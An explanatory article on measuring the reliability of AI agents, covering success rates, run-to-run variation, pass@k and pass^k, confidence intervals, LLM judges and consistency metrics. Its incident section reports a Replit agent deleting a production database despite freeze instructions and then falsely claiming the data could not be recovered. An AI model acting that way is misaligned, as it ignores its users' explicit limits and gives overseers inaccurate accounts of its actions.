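# Measuring the reliability of AI agents in chat, with code execution and with research tools, and over time

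## What does it mean for an AI agent to be reliable?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for people, such as repairing software, booking a flight or writing a report from sources on the web. Its reliability is how consistently it does what someone asked under stated conditions. Engineers have long estimated the reliability of aircraft parts, reactors and railway signals, and much of the vocabulary for agent reliability comes from their work. An agent's reliability is harder to measure than a machine part's because the same agent with the same instructions can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and two people looking at its work may disagree about whether it succeeded.

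### The parts of an agent and the units of a test

A language model (from here on, a model) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that on its own only takes in text and produces more text. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the work is complete or a person has to step in. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an article by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the loop with travel expenses. The agent transcribes each photographed receipt, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent can ask the user whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again.

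An agent's tools are the services it acts through, such as a search engine, an email account or a program that runs code. Without a connection to the expense system, the model in the example could read a receipt but not file it. The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies the tools, instructions and memory and runs the loop. Two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently because their scaffolds differ. A reliability figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold and tools, and it is a common mistake to quote it for the model alone.

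Testers give an agent a task, which is a piece of work with defined inputs and a stated criterion for success. A run is one attempt at the task, from start to finish. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the criterion, so an agent that meets it in 45 of 50 runs has a success rate of 90%. The criterion should concern the outcome of the run. In an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The guide also warns that an average over many tasks hides differences between their success rates, which might be 90% on one task and 50% on another.

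### One request, three deployment modes

Suppose a sales manager asks a model to "find last year's sales trend and explain it". How the model responds depends on its deployment mode, the form in which the manager is using it.

A chat-only system answers in text and cannot run code or look anything up. It is not strictly an agent, but it is the natural point of comparison. It has no access to the company's figures, so it should ask for them rather than invent a trend and a plausible explanation. If the manager pastes in twelve monthly totals, the model can work out the changes in its text, but any arithmetic mistake will end up in the answer because no program checks the calculation.

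A code-execution agent can write and run programs and change files. Given access to the sales database, it writes a query, runs it, computes the monthly changes and drafts the explanation. Having a program do the arithmetic removes one source of error but introduces others. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda for database specialists, describes several that still produce a normal-looking answer. A query can run without errors but be based on a misreading of the request, for instance by counting orders when the manager meant paid invoices. The result can be correct but incomplete because the database interface returned only one page of records, so sales may seem to collapse in the autumn. The agent can also have all the information it needs and still miscalculate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and metrics, gives the example of an agent that has the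 start and end times of thirty one-mile runs and gets the individual times wrong. If the agent can write to the database, a mistaken command can destroy the records the manager was asking about.

A research agent searches for sources, reads them and writes an answer or report from them. It might combine internal memos with the trade press and trace a dip in sales to a competitor's launch, an explanation no sales table would contain. It might also rely on a superseded document or cite a page that does not support the claim. Success is harder to judge in research than in coding. A tester can check a program by running tests on it, but experts may disagree about whether a report is complete, and the right answer changes as the underlying pages change. Anthropic recommends checking separately whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts and whether the sources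 are authoritative.

Many products mix these modes. For example, a system used through a chat window may also be able to search and run code. The system's abilities during the run are what matter for an estimate.

### Two failures outside the laboratory

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a support chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. Part of the reply, quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, invited customers who had already travelled to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same site that did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets, applied, and got no refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable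 submission", found that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the website against another, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is evidence about unreviewed answers in chat, not about language models in particular.

In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a production database, the one holding live data. Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application for SaaStr, his community for software companies. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeatedly instructed the agent to freeze all changes, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent produced a false statement that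 the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it. Fortune (2025) quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. These remedies all concern the software and permissions around the model, which fits the cause SaaStr reported. The test and live versions of the application had shared a single database, and the users had not realised this.

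Neither incident gives a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many questions the chatbot answered correctly and how many sessions Replit's agent completed without harm.

### Capability and reliability

Both systems could presumably do their jobs much of the time. Capability is whether an agent can ever do a task, while reliability is whether it does the task each time. Anthropic phrases the two as questions for a development team: "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?"

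Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) compares two models with equal accuracy, one of which fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks while the other fails on a different set each time. For example, a manager might need ten reports every Monday and have two agents that each get 60% of them right on average. One agent always gets the same six right, so the manager can rely on those and give the other four to an analyst. The other has a 60% chance of getting each report right, so all ten need checking every week, and the chance that it gets a given report right five Mondays in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

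Rabanser and colleagues concede that the distinction between accuracy and consistency would disappear if models became perfectly accurate, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they argue that current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones. This argument is weaker for any particular task, where an agent may come close to perfect accuracy. Even at 99% accuracy, however, an agent fails ten times in every thousand runs, and a user would want to know whether those failures are predictable. Consistency is not enough on its own either, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so Rabanser and colleagues also measure robustness, predictability and safety.

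### What a reliability claim has to contain

Engineers settled on a definition of reliability long before AI agents existed. Adams's *Reliability*, a short NASA handout, defines it as the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure for a given period under given conditions. A statement of reliability that omits any of these parts is incomplete. Adams gives the example of an aircraft navigation unit with a 0.9991 probability of operating as its requirements document demands for the next ten hours of flight, or a 9 in 10,000 chance of failure. The *reliability* entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, has much the same wording and lists the mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance among the conditions.

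The period matters because two products with the same average lifetime can have different chances of lasting through it. Adams compares two products for a ten-hour mission, both of which last 100 hours on average. If the first fails at a constant rate, its chance of lasting ten hours is *e* to the power −10/100, or 0.905. If the lifetimes of the second follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours, ten hours is 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance is 0.988. The first product is therefore about eight times as likely to fail during the mission.

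Hours of operation are often the wrong unit for measuring an agent's reliability, because agents do not wear out like pumps. Adams notes that reliability can also be measured over demands, as with a car starter, which either works or fails each time someone turns the key. Each run of an agent is a demand in this sense.

The other parts transfer less easily. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical formula does not yet fit agents, because an agent can reach a correct result by unsafe steps, because nobody can list in advance all the web pages and requests it will meet, and because the software and data around it keep changing. They propose to measure behaviour now and develop the formal theory in parallel. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) are less willing to wait. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, they argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a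 specified set of operating conditions (the "operational envelope") and documented evidence, and that engineers should write all this down before they give a system more autonomy. The disagreement shrinks when the claim is narrow enough, because a company that uses one agent for sales questions can come close to listing what it will face, which no one can do for a general-purpose assistant.

For the sales manager's agent, such a claim might define failure as either a monthly total that differs from the finance ledger or any change to the database. The operating conditions would be English-language questions from the sales team about the last two financial years, with read-only access. The evidence would be 300 runs on a named version of the model and scaffold, 291 of them successful, and a log of errors since launch.

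Defining failure takes judgement. Pan and colleagues include wrong results and unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and even correct answers that follow from invalid reasoning. They would also count a system's behaviour as reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or refers the matter to a person. That seems right for a dangerous task, but without a limit, an agent that refused everything would have a perfect record. Criteria can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a simulated flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

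Evidence of reliability can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that it supports a claim only for the exact configuration tested, so whenever someone changes the prompt, model, tools or workflow, the affected parts need new tests. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed, so testing the model alone would not be enough. An out-of-date document collection can cause this even if the model hasn't changed, so evidence from before launch must be supplemented with monitoring afterwards.

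### Who checks the output

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish settings where a reviewer can catch errors, as with many coding assistants, from settings where the output is the final action. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

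An agent that succeeds 90% of the time fails 100 times in 1,000 runs. With no reviewer, all 100 failures take effect. A reviewer who catches nine in ten lets 10 through, so agent and reviewer together fail 1% of the time. An unreviewed agent would need a 99% success rate to match that. The result depends heavily on how many failures the reviewer catches, and a wrong sales total in fluent prose is easy to miss. Moffatt had no reason to be suspicious, so he was not acting as a reviewer. A reviewer also has to catch a failure before it takes effect. Lemkin was watching Replit's agent closely, but he found out about the deletion after it had happened.

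People still check much of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents and found that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, while 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. People review less as they gain experience and as tasks get harder. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they had partly replaced approval in advance with supervision while the agent worked. Across customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures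 come from one company's traffic, Claude itself did the classifying, and a person who appears to be involved may have clicked "approve" without reading.

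## How is a success rate estimated, and how certain is the estimate?

In the example claim, the sales manager's agent succeeded in 291 of 300 runs, a success rate of 97%. Another 300 runs would probably give a slightly different rate, and 300 runs on other questions might give a very different one. How much the rate could vary depends on why runs differ and how the testers spread them over tasks. Grading mistakes can also make the rate wrong, and more runs would not reveal them.

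### Why identical runs differ

A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks the next token by a random draw. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely one. A different token may only change the phrasing in a chat, but Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that in an agent it can become a different search query or file edit, whose result then feeds into every later step.

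This variation remains even at temperature zero, which should remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests for the fixes. They made ten passes through the set at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in all. At temperature zero, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% between passes. In one pair of runs on the same task, the first 93 tokens were identical, and then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

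Rounding errors can change a model's output even at temperature zero. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The errors in a model are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests the hardware handles together). The accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations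 with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers.

A user who sends the same request twice to the same service, without knowingly changing anything, can still get different answers, even at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happens because parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because it found that the relevant calculations repeat exactly when their inputs do. It attributes the differences to server load instead. A busy server handles larger batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one person's answer depends on how many other people are using the service. The company asked a model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave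 his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical.

That remedy slows the model down. A test job took 42 seconds instead of 26, although LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in its own serving software. The remedy also does not control changes in the agent's surroundings. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws cannot stop a web page from changing or a database from timing out. Testers can replay recorded tool results, but this measures the agent under narrower conditions than its users will meet.

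### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Since runs differ, an agent has a probability of success on each task, *p*. Two measures describe what happens over several runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent, then for a single task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The figure for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

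Pass@k comes from tests of code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a better way to estimate it and applied it to OpenAI's Codex model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts. The measure suits a programmer who can test every attempt and throw away the failures. Without such tests, much of the gain from extra attempts disappears. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used tests to pick the best of 100 attempts, but 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability.

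A customer who asks an agent to change a flight usually gets one attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for such cases. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. The agents served customers of an online shop and an airline, whom another model simulated, and a program compared the final database with the correct one. In the shop, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its chance of succeeding in all eight runs was only about 25%.

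To estimate either measure, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what would happen if they picked k of those n runs at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, 0.8⁵, gives 33%. This shortcut is too high on average because overestimating the success rate *p* raises p⁵ by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Chen and colleagues warn against the equivalent shortcut for pass@k, which is too low on average.

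### Agents with the same average

Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while agent B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Their average success rates are the same. For A, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, which is above 0.99. For B, both are 0.8, because repeating a task never changes the result. Retrying a failed task once would therefore succeed 80% of the time for A, but never for B.

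GPT-4o's results in the shop lie between these extremes. If it had a 61% chance of passing every task, it would have passed all eight attempts at a task only 2% of the time, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has described the same mixture of easier and harder tasks for an agent using GPT-5, a later model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent's predicted success rate is 50%. For the GPT-5 agent this was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied on the rest. "Always" may not mean a 100% chance of success, because METR's standard procedure is six runs per task, and an agent with a 90%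 chance would pass all six 53% of the time.

Two other studies also give counts for each task. *AgentLens* (2026) tested coding agents on 32 combinations of a scenario and a persona, using a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, chosen to expose variation. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on 50 tasks, using OpenAI's Astra model. The table shows their results alongside those of agents A and B and two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The table is not a ranking, because the tasks differ.

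| Agent | Succeeds in all five runs | Varies | Fails in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hypothetical) | 33% | 67% | under 0.1% |
| B (hypothetical) | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| DeepSWE-preview (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5.1 (*AgentLens*) | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| Astra (*cua-speedrun*) | 84% | 4% | 12% |

Astra is close to agent B. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%, so four more attempts added almost nothing to its success rate. GLM-5.1 is closer to agent A. A single run would not have distinguished the two patterns, and the best of several runs can also mislead. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task, but one of them scored well below that in other runs. Scores varied most on complex tasks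 that involved several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make and so more chances to make a mistake.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The difference between A and B also determines how precisely testers can measure them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. An estimate can then be off because the sample was unusually easy or hard, or because the runs on those tasks went unusually well or badly. With T tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the estimated success rate is:

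Var = (variance of *p* between tasks) / T + (mean of p(1 − p)) / (T × K)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For example, an evaluation might run each agent five times on each of 100 tasks. For agent A, *p* is the same for every task, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.16/500, which gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. For agent B, *p* is always 0 or 1, so the second term is zero. The first is 0.16/100, which gives a standard error of 4 points. Twenty runs per task would halve A's standard error to 0.9 points but leave B's at 4, which can only be reduced by testing on more tasks.

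Treating B's 500 runs as independent gives an uncertainty of 1.8 points, which is far too small. Most testers want to know about tasks they haven't tried, so their estimate of the uncertainty must include the first term. If a user cares only about these 100 tasks, the first term drops out and B's success rate is known exactly. A company whose agent produces the same ten reports every Monday is in roughly that position.

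Both terms matter for real agents. Devstral-2, in one scaffold, averaged 63.5% on the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between passes. The formula then gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a single pass and 1.9 for the average of ten. Ten times the computing therefore added very little precision about software issues in general, although it made the estimate for these 500 tasks much more precise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) made 52 runs per pairing on a single coding task. Those runs can show in detail how results vary on that task, but they provide almost no evidence about how an agent would do on another.

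Miller works through a middle case, in which the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the estimated success rate by a third, and no number of runs per task can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of tasks requires the same number of runs as running each task twice, but cuts the variance by half. However, someone has to write and check each new task, while another run needs only computing time.

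Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make a score vary less. In a true-or-false test with the same even spread of probabilities, temperature zero turns each one into 0 or 1, which removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between tasks. Lowering the temperature can also change what the agent can do. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

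### From standard error to interval

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so B's interval is roughly 72% to 88%. A method that produces 95% intervals should capture the true value 95 times in 100. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, so it works badly when there are few results.

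Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the usual method's 95% intervals contained that rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The method fails when an agent gets a perfect score. For 20 successes in 20 tasks, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. For the sales agent's 291 successes in 300 independent runs, it runs from 94.4% to 98.4%. Miller considers the usual method adequate for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues don't disagree, but many agent tests have only tens of tasks.

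Neither interval is right if the results come in groups. Reading tests often put several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for the tendency of results in the same group to rise and fall together:

SE² = SE²(ungrouped) + (1/n²) × the sum, over pairs of different results in the same group, of (score₁ − mean)(score₂ − mean)

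Here n is the number of results, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The extra term is near zero if results within a group are unrelated, and if they are always the same, each group counts as one result. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. In an agent test, tasks that share a code repository or customer database form a group, as do repeated runs of one task. *evalci* (2026), a software library, computes such intervals from ordinary test results. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, however, the clustered formula also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every size they tried.

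### Comparing two agents

Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve configurations with ten passes each, and the success rates of a configuration's best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If one agent beats another by two or three points in a single pass, the difference may therefore be luck. They calculate that, at the median level of variation, detecting a true two-point difference 80% of the time takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

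These numbers cover only the variation between runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) criticizes the general practice of reporting only this variation, because repeating the same questions cannot show how the result would change with different questions. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for one run per task, the standard error of the difference between two models' success rates is about √(p(1 − p)/T), where p is the success rate and T is the number of tasks. With 500 tasks and success rates near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a difference has to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

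Testers can compare two agents much more precisely by giving both the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one, so that difficulty common to both agents cancels out. Wang estimates that on Chen and colleagues' 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing or repeated runs, and two to four points with both. Once the tasks are paired, most of the noise usually comes from variation between runs, so extra runs often help in a comparison even where they would add little precision to one agent's score.

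### When no run fails

Testers hope to see no serious failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that an agent destroys data in fewer than one session in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

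The rule depends on the runs being independent. If the 300 runs were ten runs each of 30 tasks, and the agent, like B, always passes or always fails a given task, then the runs contain only 30 independent observations and the upper limit is 9.5%. Runs can also fail together because they share a server outage, a corrupted database or a memory that carries over from one run to the next. If the provider updates the model halfway through a test, the runs before and after the update measure different agents.

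Pan and colleagues report that failures in use tend to cluster, and that agents built on the same model often fail on the same cases. Shared failures make one agent less useful for checking another. Two agents that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same errors. The test runs must also resemble the runs in use, because 300 runs without a failure on easy requests give no upper bound on the failure rate for hard ones.

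### When the grader is wrong

Everything so far assumes that each run was graded correctly. A grade can be wrong because the answer key is faulty, because the agent cheated, or because the grader misjudged an honest run against a sound criterion. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing their database check is necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent could pass even if it broke the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

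Where no program can decide, as with an explanation of a sales trend, testers often use another model as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge by its sensitivity, the share of correct work it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect work it rejects. If the true success rate is θ, the expected score is:

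score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. An agent that is right half the time will score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time will score 87%. The judge also shrinks differences, since a real gap of ten points between two agents appears as six. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

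For a score of 87%, this is 0.57/0.6, or 95%.

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people mark a sample of the same work, which adds uncertainty. If people mark 100 correct and 100 incorrect pieces, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about nine points either side of the corrected success rate of 95%, cut off at 100%, even with an unlimited number of judged runs. For a highly reliable agent, nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity, so Lee and colleagues suggest marking a small pilot sample first and then choosing how many correct and incorrect pieces to add. With 180 correct and 20 incorrect pieces, the margin falls to about seven points.

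The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the test as in the sample that people marked. This may not hold. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that superficial changes to a program, including padding, could make model judges accept code they had correctly rejected. An agent that writes long-winded code might therefore get more undeserved passes than the agent used to calibrate the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration between models for this reason, and adds that small calibration sets can make the corrected figures unstable. It is safer for people to mark a sample of each agent's own work.

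In *AgentLens*, formal checks of whether the agent had finished the task accounted for 60.5% of the variance between repeated evaluations, so the judge's scores were comparatively steady. They could still be wrong, because repeating the runs does not reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If an agent fails 1% of the time and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct work, the reported failure rate will be above 10%, and nearly all the reported failures will be the judge's errors. People can correct these errors by reviewing every rejected run, which is practical when there are few. They also need to check a random sample of accepted runs for failures the judge missed. If the judge misses 30% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 runs with no reported failures rises from 1% to about 1.4%. If it always misses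 a particular kind of failure, the rate of that kind remains unknown.

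## What should be measured besides the success rate?

Before relying on an agent, a sales manager would want to know whether the same reports fail every week, whether a typing error or a slow server can cause a failure, whether the agent gives any warning, and how much damage a failure does. Even a correctly graded success rate does not show these things. Rabanser and colleagues group these questions into four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and measure them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. They took the dimensions from engineering standards for aircraft, reactors, cars, railways and process plants, which share these concerns under different names.

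### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs at the same task agree in succeeding or failing. If a share p̂ of the runs at a task succeed, the task's score is:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The agent's score is the average of its task scores.

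Two more metrics compare trajectories, the sequences of actions an agent takes. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon distance between pairs of runs. That distance is zero when both runs use every type of action in the same proportions, and it rises as the proportions diverge. The second compares the order of the actions. Testers count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. If the sales agent searches, queries, calculates and writes in one run, but queries before it searches in the next, the proportions are identical, so it scores 1 on the first metric. Turning one order into the other takes two substitutions in four actions, so it scores 0.5 on the second.

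The order of an agent's actions can matter even when every run succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that sometimes charges a customer's credit card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards. If something interrupts the agent after it charges the card but before it checks the stock, the customer may have paid for an item the shop does not have.

The fourth metric, resource consistency, is about cost and time:

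resource consistency = e^(−average CV)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The average covers quantities such as cost, time and the number of calls to outside services. If their CVs average 0.5, the score is 0.61. A company cannot budget for an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same request.

### A correction to the first formula

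The preprint of the paper used a different formula for outcome consistency. It divided the sample variance of a task's results by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the ratio from 1. Sample variance is calculated with a denominator of K − 1 instead of K, the number of runs, which is correct for estimating the variance of a larger population. For pass-or-fail results, it always equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for any task whose runs disagreed, which gave a score of −0.25 that the software raised to zero. A task with four successes in five runs scored zero, as did a task with three, so the metric was just the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

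Four readers noticed the mistake independently. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the results, describes the remedy as using K in place of K − 1. That change alone would have made the ratio 1 and left every disputed task at zero. The new formula also needs a different denominator, 1/4, the largest variance any pass-or-fail task can have. With both changes, the formula becomes 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which equals (2p̂ − 1)².

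The new denominator makes the minimum score depend on accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues' term for the average success rate, although they designed their metrics to be independent of it. An agent with accuracy *a* can no longer score below (2a − 1)². An agent that is right 13% of the time scores at least 0.55 simply because it fails so often, while one that is right half the time can score anything from 0 to 1.

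The corrected score is also too generous when there are few runs. If the true chance of success on a task is *p*, the observed share p̂ varies around it with variance p(1 − p)/K, and squaring turns that variation into a bonus:

expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For *p* = 0.8 the true value is 0.36, but five runs give 0.49 on average. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 but gets 0.20 on average. The Princeton team chose the new formula to describe the runs it had observed, and the formula is correct for that purpose. Anyone who wants to know about future runs can remove the upward bias by replacing a score C with 1 − (1 − C) × K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, 0.60 becomes 0.50. The correction does not change the ranking of agents that had the same number of runs, but it matters when comparing a study that used three runs with one that used ten.

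If the corrected score is C, the chance that two new runs at the same task agree is (1 + C)/2, so a score of 0.50 means they agree three times in four.

### Robustness

The three robustness metrics all have the same form:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1

The score is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its original success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, and so does one that falls from 40% to 36%. Because of the cap, chance can pull the score below 1 but not push it above 1, so an agent that the change does not affect will still score slightly below 1 on average.

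To measure prompt robustness, the testers have GPT-4o rewrite each request five times the way people type, with abbreviations, fragments and spelling mistakes. A question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands becomes "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". Another version names Paris, which the agent was supposed to work out, so the rewordings are not always equivalent. To measure environment robustness, the testers change the format of data and tools but not their content. For example, flight_number becomes flightNumber, and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM. To measure fault robustness, they make tools fail, most often with timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors.

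### Predictability

A manager who knew which reports were likely to be wrong could check only those. After each run, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it succeeded, which any customer can do. They considered better methods, such as examining the probabilities inside the model or training a separate program to predict failures. But companies that sell access to the leading models do not expose those probabilities, and the separate program would need labelled examples for each model.

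Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. The testers sort the runs into ten bins by confidence, compare the average confidence with the success rate in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the runs:

calibration = 1 − Σ (runs in bin / all runs) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

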